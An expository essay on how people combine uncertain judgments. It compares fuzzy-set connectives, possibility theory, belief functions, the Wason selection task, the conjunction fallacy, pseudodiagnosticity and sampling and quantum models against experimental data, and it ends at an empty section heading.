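They suspected that people let a high degree on one feature make up for a low degree on another, as managers do when they weigh one goal against another. Zimmermann and Zysno (1980), in *Latent connectives in human decision making*, proposed a "compensatory and" that mixes a rule for "and" with a rule for "or":

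(xy)^g × (x + y − xy)^(1−g)

The first factor is the product and the second is the matching rule for "or". The number g, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. With g at 0.5, the formula gives 0.64 as the degree to which the bathtub is a metallic container, close to the students' 0.67.

No single value of g fits all the objects, however. A silver spoon was metallic to degree 0.97, a container to degree 0.26 and, by the students' ratings, a metallic container to degree 0.33. With g at 0.5 the formula gives 0.49, which is further from 0.33 than the minimum, 0.26. To match the ratings exactly, g would have to be about 0.79 for the spoon but 0.42 for the bathtub.

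In the 1980 experiment, Zimmermann and Zysno avoided the words "and" and "or" and asked for overall judgments, because they thought people might combine features in ways their language has no word for. If so, the operator could describe how people reach an overall judgment without describing what they mean by "and".

They also tested the compensatory operator on bank employees. With the help of 18 credit clerks, they broke creditworthiness down into a hierarchy of criteria, such as security and income, and wrote files for 50 fictitious applicants for a loan of 8,000 German marks. The compensatory operator predicted the overall ratings from the ratings on separate criteria better than the minimum, the maximum or a weighted geometric mean did. But the researchers estimated g from the same ratings and let it differ between parts of the hierarchy. A rule this adjustable should fit better than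 the minimum, which has no parameters to adjust.

### When averages mislead

Gediga and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving each rule one adjustable number. They reanalyzed two data sets from the 1980 paper, one from ratings of tiles and one from verbal descriptions. They compared the compensatory operator with a rescaled product, (xy)^g, and two weighted averages, one of the minimum and the maximum and the other of the bounded sum and its matching rule for "or".

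They also ran their own experiment with 85 students at Brock University in Canada. The students saw six shapes, from a circle through increasingly flat ellipses to a line, in eight colors. They used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how well each shape matched a circle, how well each color matched a target color, and how well each colored shape matched both. The target color was green for 60 students and red for the other 25.

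None of the three traditional rules fitted the ratings. The roundest ellipse scored 49% as a circle and the green color 91% as green, but the green ellipse scored 60% as a green circle, well above the minimum of 49%. The table gives the percentage of variation in the combined ratings that each adjustable rule explained.

| Rule | 1980 tiles | 1980 descriptions | Green circles, mean ratings | Green circles, individual ratings |
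|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory operator | 92.5 | 91.7 | 97.1 | 44.9 |
| Rescaled product | 87.2 | 93.9 | 97.1 | 45.4 |
| Minimum and maximum | 94.2 | 92.4 | 81.4 | 49.8 |
| Bounded sum and its "or" | 93.1 | 67.6 | 90.3 | 40.6 |

In every column, at least one other rule fit at least as well as the compensatory operator. The rescaled product, which has no component for "or", matched it on the mean ratings for green circles. Gediga and colleagues therefore suggest that people may just multiply and then stretch the result to fit the response scale. The best value of g was about two-thirds, close to the exponent that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had found when people estimated areas. However, Stevens's law did not correctly relate the ratings of the shapes to their actual areas, which is a problem for this explanation.

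The last two columns favor different rules, although they come from the same students. Gediga and colleagues use a small example to explain how this can happen. Suppose everyone's combined rating is two-thirds of the minimum plus one-third of the maximum. One person rates an object 0.9 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second, and another person gives the opposite ratings. Each then arrives at

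2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.367

The average of their combined ratings is also 0.367. But their average rating on each feature is 0.5, so the rule predicts 0.5 when applied to these averages, even though it fits both people exactly. The 1980 analyses used averages, so a good fit there doesn't show that any individual followed the operator. Shultz largely avoided this problem by calculating a separate prediction for each person.

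Individual ratings are also an imperfect guide, because each is a single, noisy answer. The best rule explained only half of the variation in them, and the minimum and maximum did better than the rescaled product by just four percentage points or so.

### Possibility as a description of belief

Possibility theory takes fuzzy sets from membership to belief. If all a doctor knows about a patient is that he is young, then the possibility that he is 30 is the degree to which 30 counts as young. As *Π-NeSy* (2025) explains, the theory uses two measures, one for what is possible and one for what is to some extent certain. Let π(u) be the possibility of a single hypothesis u. Then

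Possibility of A = the highest π(u) among the hypotheses in A

Necessity of A = 1 − possibility of not-A

Suppose four bacteria could have caused an infection, with possibilities of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The possibility that the cause is the second or the third is 0.7, the larger of their two values. The necessity that it is the first is 1 minus the possibility that it is one of the others, or 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A doctor who knows nothing can give all four a possibility of 1, which gives each a necessity of 0. According to *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025), no single probability distribution can express this state of ignorance. Possibility theory can also be a basis for reasoning with default rules.

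*Empirical Evaluation of Possibility Theory in Human Radiological Diagnosis* (Raufaste and Da Silva Neves, 1998) tested possibility theory on four experienced radiologists, who examined 24 films and reported their diagnoses and their confidence in them. Their confidence in conjunctions fitted the minimum rule and differed significantly from the product rule. For disjunctions, the data did not distinguish possibility from probability.

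Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné (2003) followed this with four experiments, reported in *Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty*. Two examined the basic measures of possibility theory. The researchers then used a new response scale to compare the theory's rules for "and" and "or" with those of probability. They concluded that human judgment is essentially qualitative and closer to possibility than to probability. They also described a qualitative shortcut that expert radiologists used for "and".

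Comparing the minimum with the product is not a decisive test of whether people follow probability theory, because multiplying probabilities is correct only for independent events. If A has a probability of 0.8 and B has a probability of 0.6, the probability of both can range from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how the events are related. The product, 0.48, applies if they are independent. The minimum, 0.6, applies if B never happens without A. Signs on an X-ray often have a common cause, so a radiologist whose confidence follows the minimum may be reasoning as probability theory requires.

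Questions about rival diagnoses would separate the theories better. Suppose a patient cannot have both of two diseases, and a radiologist rates them at 0.5 and 0.3. The rating for "one or the other" must then be 0.8 if these numbers are probabilities, but 0.5 if they are possibilities. But the 1998 study included "or" questions about mutually exclusive alternatives, and these did not distinguish the theories either.

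*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) makes a broader argument for possibility theory, based on the well-known errors in people's probability judgments. It claims that possibility theory describes intuition significantly better than probability does, because people judge how well a description fits a stereotype. But the conjunction fallacy violates possibility theory too, because any way for A and B both to be true is also a way for B to be true, so "A and B" can never be more possible than B.

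The same is true of errors with "or". *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) reports two studies in which people very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of its parts. The data showed that people were not simply reading "or" as "one but not both". Probability and possibility both forbid such judgments, and the errors looked like the result of averaging.

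Random noise could also make people who follow probability theory appear to break it. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) models people's average estimate of an event's probability as P + d − 2dP, where P is the true probability and d is the rate of random error. If d is 0.1 and two independent events each have a probability of 0.3, the model predicts average estimates of 0.34 for each event and 0.17 for both together. A researcher who multiplies 0.34 by 0.34 gets 0.12 and may conclude that people don't multiply, although their answers are wrong only because of noise.

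*Surprisingly Rational* also proposes a test in which the noise cancels out. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) = 0

because the first two terms add up to the probability of "A or B", and so do the last two. The average of people's estimates should therefore be zero for any pair of events, however noisy the estimates are. Possibilities don't have to balance in this way. If "A and B" has a possibility of 1, "A only" 0.5 and "B only" 0.2, the expression equals 1 + 0.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.3.

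### Belief functions and murder mysteries

A belief function distributes a total support of 1 over sets of hypotheses. To combine two pieces of evidence, Dempster's rule multiplies the support for each set in the first by the support for each set in the second, and gives the result to the hypotheses that the two sets share. If they share none, the rule discards the result and rescales the rest. With m₁ and m₂ for the support from each piece of evidence,

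m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) for all A and B whose overlap is C] / (1 − K)

where K is the total discarded.

Suppose a murder has four suspects, Rita, Kitty, Vincent and Wellington. A blonde hair on the victim's coat gives a support of 0.7 to "Rita or Kitty" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. A witness gives 0.5 to Vincent and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The products are:

- Rita or Kitty: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
- Vincent: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
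- Uncommitted: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- Contradictory, and therefore discarded: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Dividing by 0.65 gives 0.54 for "Rita or Kitty", 0.23 for Vincent and 0.23 uncommitted. If Kitty then produces an alibi, the 0.54 moves to Rita, who previously had no support of her own. When all the support starts on single suspects, ruling someone out this way is the same as ordinary Bayesian updating, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl notes.

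In 1985, Lori Robinson and Reid Hastie had people solve murder mysteries of this kind. After each clue, people tended to change the probability of guilt only for the suspect it concerned. Even when a clue cleared someone completely, they often left the other suspects' probabilities unchanged. That violates Bayes' rule, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. It need not conflict with belief functions, which can move the cleared suspect's support to the remaining suspects as a group without raising the support for any one of them. A computer model based on belief functions later behaved much like the people in this study.

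A simpler explanation is that people treat each suspect as a separate case. Van Wallendael and Hastie (1990), in *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes*, compared the two explanations by letting people choose which clues to see. Clearing a suspect should bring a Bayesian, and generally someone who uses belief functions, closer to a solution, so either should need fewer additional clues. Someone who treats the suspects separately should need just as many as before.

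In the first experiment, 40 students worked on a case with three or four suspects, and half of them learned at the start that one suspect had an airtight alibi. This group asked for an average of 2.37 clues about each of the other suspects, compared with 1.99 in the group without the alibi, but the difference was not significant. An alibi at the start is a weak test of belief functions because most of the support may still be uncommitted then.

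In the second experiment, with 120 students and five suspects, the alibi therefore came after 5, 10 or 15 clues. A later alibi should help more, because by then there should be support for pairs such as "Rita or Kitty". Only 15 of the 80 students due to receive it after 15 clues got that far before naming a culprit, so the researchers compared only the other two timings. Students asked for about the same total number of clues whether the alibi came after 5 clues (13.2) or after 10 (12.4).

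In the third experiment, with another 120 students, some clues referred to several suspects at once, to encourage people to think in sets. Each student saw 15 clues per case and about four times changed the probabilities in a way that didn't balance, whether none, 20% or 40% of the available clues referred to several suspects.

Van Wallendael and Hastie favor the idea that people treat suspects separately, partly because Bayesian updating and belief functions both require much more memory. They admit that their evidence is inconclusive because this account predicts no difference in all three experiments. People may also have used the alibi to become more certain instead of finishing sooner. In the second experiment, 70% of those who received an early alibi named the right suspect, compared with 57% of those who received a late one and 26% of those who received none. One result from the same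 experiment fits belief functions better. Unbalanced changes became less common as clues accumulated, as they should when support moves from large sets to small ones.

Later work suggests that people do sometimes give support to a group as a whole. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a criminal was one of two men, Albert and Bruce, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it was a woman, Emma. If Albert is cleared, Bayes' rule raises Bruce from 40% to 67% and Emma from 20% to 33%. Someone who keeps "a man" at 80% will instead give all of it to Bruce. *Category-based updating* (Zhao and Osherson, 2014) reports two experiments in which the probabilities of salient categories tended to stay the same. A belief function that gives a support of 0.8 to "Albert or Bruce" likewise transfers all of it to Bruce when Albert is cleared.

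### How the question affects the result

The students in the murder mysteries had to give each suspect a single probability, so they could not report support for "Rita or Kitty" as a pair. Van Wallendael and Hastie suggest that a freer response format might reveal such support. Curley and Golden (1994), in *Using Belief Functions to Represent Degrees of Belief*, took that approach, representing people's beliefs with belief functions rather than single probabilities.

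The wording of the question also matters. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* distinguishes the likelihood of a hypothesis from the weight of the evidence for it. If one suspect becomes more likely to be guilty, the others must become less likely, but good evidence against one suspect doesn't weaken the evidence against another. A juror's judgments could therefore fit probability theory when the question is how likely each suspect is to be guilty, and belief functions when it is how strong the case against each one is.

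Renaming the scale may not be enough to produce such a difference, since the four radiologists gave the same confidence judgments whether they expressed them as probabilities or possibilities. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people answer particular questions than about a single measure of uncertainty they use for everything.

### Human data in fuzzy set theory

The compensatory operator became part of fuzzy set theory because the minimum and the product had failed to match people's ratings. Lotfi Zadeh, who founded the theory, wrote in his foreword to Zimmermann's book that Zimmermann's group was the first to introduce a family of connectives that users can adjust to fit an application. Mathematicians later studied compensatory operators in their own right, and engineers adopted them. *On Appropriate Selection of Fuzzy Aggregation Operators in Medical Decision Support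 System* (2013) justifies their use partly by describing them as adequate models of how humans combine criteria.

The compensatory operator fits more closely, but when it combines features two at a time, the result depends on how they are grouped. Suppose three features have degrees of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and g is 0.5. Combining the first two and then adding the third gives 0.41, but combining the last two and then adding the first gives 0.29. The minimum is 0.2 in either order. Anyone who uses the compensatory operator therefore needs a reason for choosing one grouping, or has to combine all the features at once.

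*Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* defends belief functions differently, starting from requirements that any measure of belief should meet. One is that a set of hypotheses must never get less belief than any of its subsets. The people who judged "A or B" less likely than A broke this requirement, but that is no reason to drop it, because "A or B" is true whenever A is.

Whether the human data made fuzzy set theory more correct depends on what the theory is for. If it is meant to describe what people mean by "metallic container", their ratings are the right evidence, because the meaning of a phrase depends on how people use it. A rule that fits the ratings better is then more correct, although the reanalysis by Gediga and colleagues shows that other rules fit about as well. If the theory is meant to help a bank decide whom to lend to, agreement with credit clerks shows only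 that it describes their judgments. To show that compensation leads to better lending, researchers would have to compare the ratings with how many borrowers repaid, which was impossible in the credit study because its 50 applicants were fictitious.

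## Checking that a departure from the norm is real

When people's answers differ from what a norm seems to require, the mistake may be the researcher's. The radiologists whose confidence in "A and B" followed the minimum, for instance, may have been reasoning as probability theory requires, because the product is correct only for independent signs. So researchers have to check that people's answers really conflict with a norm before asking whether those answers give any reason to change it.

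Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, list four premises that a researcher needs in order to call a common answer irrational:

- The theory is the right standard for the task.
- The researcher has translated the task correctly into the theory's terms, including any background assumptions people bring to it.
- The researcher has translated people's answer correctly into those terms.
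- The translated answer contradicts the theory, given the translated task.

A charge of irrationality rests on several assumptions, and it fails if any of them is false. One is that the normative theory is the right standard for judging people's reasoning. Deciding whether it is, which Crupi and Girotto call arbitration, takes philosophical argument. Researchers can check the other assumptions by experiment or calculation, and Crupi and Girotto argue that the best-known disputes about human rationality in this field have really been about those.

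### Translating the task: Wason's four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. The participant sees four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other.

In the classical analysis, only a card with a vowel and an odd number can make the rule false. The cards to turn are therefore the A, which might have an odd number on the back, and the 7, which might have a vowel. Turning the 2 is useless because the rule allows anything on its back. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) gives the results of early studies, in which only 4% of people chose the A and the 7. Another 46% chose the A and the 2, 33% chose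 the A alone, and 7% chose all but the K.

Later results were somewhat better. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, collected 104 experiments with abstract rules like this one. Among people who gave one of those four answers, 19% chose the classically correct pair. In 80 experiments with rules about what people may or must do, such as an age limit for drinking beer, the figure was 64%.

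Oaksford and Chater translated the task differently to account for the same data. In their version, the rule is a claim about a large population from which the four cards are a sample, and people want the cards that will best help them decide whether the rule holds or letters and numbers are unrelated. Their everyday example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. It seems sensible to ask someone who has eaten tripe how they feel, and to ask someone who is sick what they ate. Asking healthy people what they ate is less promising, because few people eat tripe.

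The calculation makes this precise. Call the "if" part of the rule p and the "then" part q. Suppose p is true of 10% of cards and q of 20%, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start. Out of 100 cards, one would expect:

| Card | If q always follows p | If p and q are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 10 | 2 |
| p and not q | 0 | 8 |
| q and not p | 10 | 18 |
| Neither | 80 | 72 |

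If one hypothesis has probability x and the other 1 − x, the uncertainty about which is true is

−x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

This equals 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The value of turning a card is how much it should reduce this uncertainty on average.

The card that shows p is certain to have q on its back if the rule holds, and has q there 20% of the time if it doesn't, so the overall chance of finding q is 60%. Finding q raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 83%, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The other 40% of the time, the back shows not-q, which refutes the rule and leaves no uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits.

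The card that shows q has p on its back half the time if the rule holds, but only 10% of the time otherwise. Finding p raises the probability of the rule to 83%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 36%. The card that shows not-q could refute the rule, but the chance of finding p on its back is only 5%. The table gives the expected gains for this case and for one where p and q are common.

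| Card showing | p true of 10%, q of 20% | p true of 40%, q of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.61 bits | 0.31 bits |
| q | 0.15 bits | 0.12 bits |
| not-q | 0.05 bits | 0.24 bits |
| not-p | 0.01 bits | 0.09 bits |

The cards people usually choose are the most informative ones when p and q are rare, but the classical pair, p and not-q, is more informative when p and q are common. Oaksford and Chater therefore need what they call the rarity assumption, that people expect the properties in a hypothesis to apply to few things. Most everyday categories, such as tables and gorillas, do apply to very few objects.

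*Optimal data selection*, a 2003 review by Oaksford and Chater, revised the model slightly, and the figures above follow the revised version for a rule with no exceptions. The review also describes evidence that people's choices depend on frequencies. In a 1997 experiment, people tested a rule by drawing cards from a stack showing q and a stack showing not-q. As q became more common, they drew fewer q cards and more not-q cards, as the model predicts. In another study, people had to test whether a disease causes a raised temperature, and said how many patients out of 100 they wanted to examine from each of the four groups. About 70% wanted some from every group, but more from the groups corresponding to p and q, which is hard to explain if they were looking only for counterexamples.

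### Objections to optimal data selection

According to Ragni and colleagues, the original instructions were to decide whether the rule was true of the four cards on the table. If so, frequencies in a larger population are irrelevant, and the A and the 7 are the right cards to turn over. Wason himself raised this objection. Oaksford and Chater reply that no meaningful scientific hypothesis concerns only four objects, so we can learn about hypothesis testing from the task only if people treat the cards as a sample. That is a good reason to study the sampling version, but it doesn't change the question participants were given. Someone who took the rule to be about cards in general may have reasoned well about a different question.

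The statistical analysis is also open to dispute. According to *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), the psychologist Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. The choice of rival hypothesis matters because the gains above assume that the only alternative to the rule is no relationship.

Attempts to change people's choices by changing the frequencies have had mixed results. Two of the three experiments that Klaus Oberauer and two colleagues ran in 1999 showed no effect. Oaksford and Chater point out that in those two the experimenters described a pack of 1,000 cards, a random sample of about 50 from it, and then four cards from that sample, so participants may not have assumed that the sample resembled the pack. When Oaksford and a colleague dropped the extra step and showed people 40 cards one at a time, the predicted effects appeared. But *On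 selecting evidence to test hypotheses* notes that in experiments by Masasi Hattori, who developed a version of the model, most participants were not sensitive to the probabilities.

The model's good fit to older experiments is weaker support than it looks. Oaksford and Chater fitted the model to 34 experiments with 845 participants, and the data justified rejecting it in only one. But for each experiment they chose the frequencies of p and q that gave the best fit, adjusting two numbers to match four. The model could still have failed, since it cannot fit a result in which everyone turns all four cards. The best-fitting frequencies averaged 22% and 27%, which are plausible for fairly rare properties. When Oberauer and his colleagues instead used the frequencies they had given participants, the model fitted poorly.

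The combinations of cards people choose are also a problem for the model. Ragni and colleagues tested whether people decide on each card separately. In one experiment with 351 participants, the variety of combinations was 2.8 bits. They then simulated the experiment 10,000 times, keeping each card's popularity but choosing the cards independently. The average variety was 3.13 bits, and no simulation was as low as 2.8. People therefore choose cards in sets, whereas the later versions of optimal data selection predict only how often they choose each card. According to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, Oaksford regards independent choice as a convenience for measuring fit, not a central part of the theory.

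Participants may also misunderstand the task in simpler ways. Gebauer and Laming reported in 1997 that some took "one side" and "the other side" to mean the front and the back, and that their choices were logical given how they read the instructions. But Oaksford and Chater note that earlier attempts to remove this ambiguity had not improved performance.

A better test of a translation is to change the setting so that the intended reading is hard to miss. Achourioti, Fugard and Stenning (2014), in *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing*, describe such a test with syllogisms, arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". They argue that most people allow for exceptions when simply asked to draw a conclusion. When the problem was presented as a dispute, people reasoned more as classical logic requires.

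The selection task is therefore poor evidence that people are irrational, because they may be answering a different question from the one the experimenter scored. Their usual choices are good answers to at least one such question. The evidence that they choose cards by expected information is weaker, given Hattori's results and the way people combine cards.

### Translating the answer: the conjunction fallacy

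A person's background assumptions cannot justify every apparent mistake. For example, "x and y" cannot be more probable than x, whatever the person knows or assumes, because every case of "x and y" is also a case of x. People who judge "x and y" more probable commit the conjunction fallacy, unless the researcher has misunderstood what they mean.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had majored in philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. They also asked physicians to rank the symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Most thought "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" more probable than "partial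 paralysis". Across several such cases, an average of 91% of physicians made the error of judging a combination of symptoms more probable than one of the symptoms alone.

Critics have suggested several interpretations of these answers that would make them consistent with probability theory. Perhaps people who see the two statements side by side take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% still chose the conjunction. They also asked 62 physicians how they had interpreted a symptom on the list, and 60 had taken it to be one among others rather than the patient's only symptom.

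In another of their experiments, professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group gave estimates about three times as high for a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "suspension but no invasion".

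People make the conjunction error even in problems that don't use the word "and", so misreading "and" as "or" can't be the whole explanation. Some people may read it that way because, in everyday English, "invite friends and colleagues" doesn't limit the invitation to people who are both. In a problem without the word, Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can appear only if the shorter one does. With real money at stake, 65% chose the longer sequence. This result also counts against the suggestion that people take "probable" to mean "plausible", because students who wanted the money had a reason to choose the likelier sequence, whatever they thought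 the word meant.

Later experiments tested these reinterpretations more directly. In 2004 Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson asked people about a randomly chosen Scandinavian and listed "has blond hair and does not have blue eyes" as a separate option. This gave people little reason to read "has blond hair" as ruling out blue eyes, but many still rated "blond hair and blue eyes" above "blond hair". In 2012 Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi responded to a renewed proposal that people misread "and", and concluded that the misreading does not account for the fallacy.

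The conjunction fallacy is therefore a real departure from probability theory, although how often people commit it depends on the format of the question. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave a larger figure for the conjunction. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did.

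In 2013 Tentori, Crupi and Selena Russo tested which kinds of added detail produce the conjunction fallacy. They described someone with a degree in violin performance and asked whether that person was more likely to be an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Almost everyone owns an umbrella, so adding that detail hardly lowers the probability. The violin degree is evidence that the person gives music lessons, but it has no bearing on whether they own an umbrella. Across four studies, the fallacy depended on whether the evidence supported the added detail, not on how probable the detail was. When asked how high a probability is, people seem to be influenced by how much the evidence raises it.

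### Applying the norm: pseudodiagnosticity

Sometimes a researcher translates both the task and the answer correctly but misapplies the norm. Crupi and Girotto give the example of pseudodiagnosticity, the supposed tendency to ask for useless evidence.

Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, H or G, and has both a fever and a rash. The doctor knows that 65% of people with H get a fever. She may look up one more figure: how often people with G get a fever, how often people with H get a rash, or how often people with G get a rash. In experiments like this, most participants ask how often people with H get a rash.

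The researchers who reported in 1979 that people ask about the rash in H considered this choice a mistake. If 65% of patients with H have a fever, a fever supports H when the rate in G is 10%, but supports G when that rate is 90%. They therefore thought people should ask about fever in G, which completes the likelihood ratio for fever. Asking about the rash in H leaves the doctor with only one of the two rates needed for each symptom's ratio.

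But the doctor can learn something without a complete likelihood ratio. In 2009 Crupi, Tentori and Luigi Lombardi argued that the popular choice is the best one for a Bayesian. A simple calculation shows how this can be, if we assume that the symptoms are conditionally independent and that every unknown rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its average is 0.5.

Before looking anything up, the doctor gives H a weight of 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325 and G a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability of H is then 0.325 / 0.575, or 57%, so she would diagnose H and be right 57% of the time.

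Let r be the rate of rashes in H. If she learns r, the weights become 0.65 × r for H and 0.25 for G, so she should diagnose H if r is above about 0.38 and G otherwise. Over all values of r, the larger weight averages 0.373 and the sum of the two averages 0.575. Her chance of a correct diagnosis is therefore 0.373 / 0.575, or 65%.

If she instead learns s, the rate of fever in G, the weights become 0.325 for H and 0.5 × s for G. The larger weight averages 0.356, so her chance of being right is 0.356 / 0.575, or 62%. Learning the rate of rashes in G also gives 62%, so the best figure to ask for is the rate of rashes in H, which was supposed to be useless.

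The rash rate in H can change the balance more because the calculation multiplies it by 0.65 and the other unknown figures by only 0.5. This advantage disappears if the known fever rate is below one half. If it is 35%, asking about the rash rate in H gives a 62% chance of being right, while asking for either of the other figures gives 66%.

This shows that the participants' choice in the 65% case wasn't a mistake, but it doesn't show that they chose for a Bayesian reason. Someone who keeps asking about the disease she has in mind would choose the same figure. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by lowering the known rate to 35%, since a Bayesian with these assumptions should then switch. Crupi and Girotto report that critics of the 2009 paper rejected its conclusion but proposed a new analysis instead of defending the original charge of error.

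### Keeping the norm and adding noise

The conjunction fallacy remains after the checks on translation, so it needs an explanation. One possibility is that people's underlying reasoning follows probability theory, but a noisy process distorts the answers they give. On this account, the answers are still wrong. Someone who bets on the longer sequence of die rolls has made a bad bet, whatever process led her to it.

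*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2014) gives the simplest account. To judge how probable an event is, a person recalls a number of cases and counts those in which it happened, with a small chance d of misreading each case. These errors pull average estimates toward the middle of the scale, as the earlier example of two independent events showed.

The same noise can produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose A has a probability of 30% and "A and B" has a probability of 27%. With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 34% and about 32%. If a person counts ten remembered cases for each judgment, random variation will make the estimate for "A and B" higher than the estimate for A more than a third of the time.

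Equal noise in both judgments doesn't explain why 85% of students got the Linda problem wrong, because it would make the conjunction come out higher at most half the time. So Costello and Watts allow for more noise in judging conjunctions, which raises low estimates further. If d is 0.1 for A but 0.2 for "A and B", the averages in the example become 34% and 36%, and more people will make the error than put the two in the right order.

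The violinist experiment is harder to explain by noise. The noise account implies that the fallacy should be most common when the conjunction is nearly as probable as the single event, so the umbrella should produce it more often than the music lessons. Tentori and her colleagues designed their studies partly to test this prediction, and it failed. Random noise may contribute to the fallacy, but it doesn't explain why people prefer one added detail to another.

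### The Bayesian sampler

In 2020 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that the pull toward the middle is a sensible correction. People who save effort by imagining only a few cases shouldn't take the result at face value. Someone who imagines eight cases and finds the event in all of them has little reason to call it certain. In the Bayesian sampler, she adjusts her count with a prior:

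estimate = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

N is the number of samples, S is the number that contain the event, and b is the strength of the prior. When b is 1, she in effect adds one imaginary sample with the event and one without, so if all eight samples contain the event, her estimate is 9/10.

If N is 8 and b is 1, the average estimate for an event with probability P is 0.1 + 0.8P. The noise model gives the same average when d is 0.1, so average estimates for single events, and for combinations with "and" or "or", can't distinguish the models. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities and for how much a person's estimates vary. The table compares these predictions, assuming eight samples in both models and measuring variation by the standard deviation.

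| | Noise model | Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for an event with a true probability of 30% | 34% | 34% |
| Variation in that estimate | 17 points | 13 points |
| Average estimate for an impossible event | 10% | 10% |
| Variation in that estimate | 11 points | None |
| Estimate of A given B, if each has a probability of 10% and they always occur together | About 50% | 90% |

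The last row shows the largest difference. In the noise model, a person picks out the cases in which B seems to have happened. Because B is rare, half of the cases she picks are ones in which B did not happen but she misread it as having happened, and A seldom appears in those. In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only cases in which B happened, finds A in all of them, and makes the usual correction.

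Zhu, Sanborn and Chater ran two experiments that included such judgments, and their model predicted the average answers better. In 2023 Joakim Sundh and the same three researchers compared the models' predictions of how the variation in people's estimates depends on the average estimate. The results again favored the model in which people draw a small number of samples and adjust the result using a prior. This is better evidence than a good fit to averages, because the same few parameters have to fit both the bias and the variation.

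### Quantum probability as a rival

Other psychologists argue that people follow different rules of probability, taken from the mathematics of quantum theory. They use this mathematics because it allows the answer to one question to change the answer to the next. They need not claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

In the simplest version, a person's state of belief is an arrow of length 1, and each possible answer is a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction. Once the person accepts an answer, the arrow turns to that answer's direction.

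Suppose the arrow for Linda is 20 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", and those two directions are 60 degrees apart. The probabilities are:

- Feminist: cos² 20° = 0.88
- Bank teller: cos² 80° = 0.03
- Feminist and then bank teller: cos² 20° × cos² 60° = 0.22

In the quantum probability explanation of the conjunction fallacy, thinking of Linda as a feminist first makes it easier to imagine her as a bank teller, so the conjunction comes out more probable than "bank teller" alone. It can never be more probable than "feminist", because its probability is that of "feminist" multiplied by a number no greater than 1. If the person considers "bank teller" first, the conjunction has a probability of less than 0.01, so the explanation requires people to start with the more probable description. Tentori and Crupi argued in 2013 that quantum probability does not explain the fallacy.

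The order of questions does affect people's answers elsewhere. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when that question came first, and 57% did when it followed a question about Al Gore. Quantum models predict that the share of people who give the same answer to both questions, whether yes or no, will be equal in the two orders. In 2014, researchers checked this prediction against 70 national surveys and found that it held closely. The test is strict because the prediction has no adjustable parameters. But it concerns opinions that people may form while answering, and it isn't evidence that quantum rules produce the conjunction fallacy.

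In 2025 Jerome Busemeyer, Emmanuel Pothos and two colleagues combined the approaches in a quantum sequential sampler, in which quantum rules help determine a person's underlying probabilities and a sampling process turns them into answers. They compared it with the Bayesian sampler on one of the largest collections of probability judgments so far, and the results favored the combined model. They found that people systematically overestimated probabilities.

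If people overestimate both events and their denials, neither of the simpler sampling accounts can explain it. For an event with probability P, the average estimates for the event and its denial are 0.1 + 0.8P and 0.1 + 0.8(1 − P), which always add up to 1. Noise or a prior that treats yes and no alike can raise low estimates and lower high ones, but it can't raise both. The Bayesian sampler could use a prior that leans toward yes, but researchers would then have to explain why people have that prior.

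### Whether such models can fit anything

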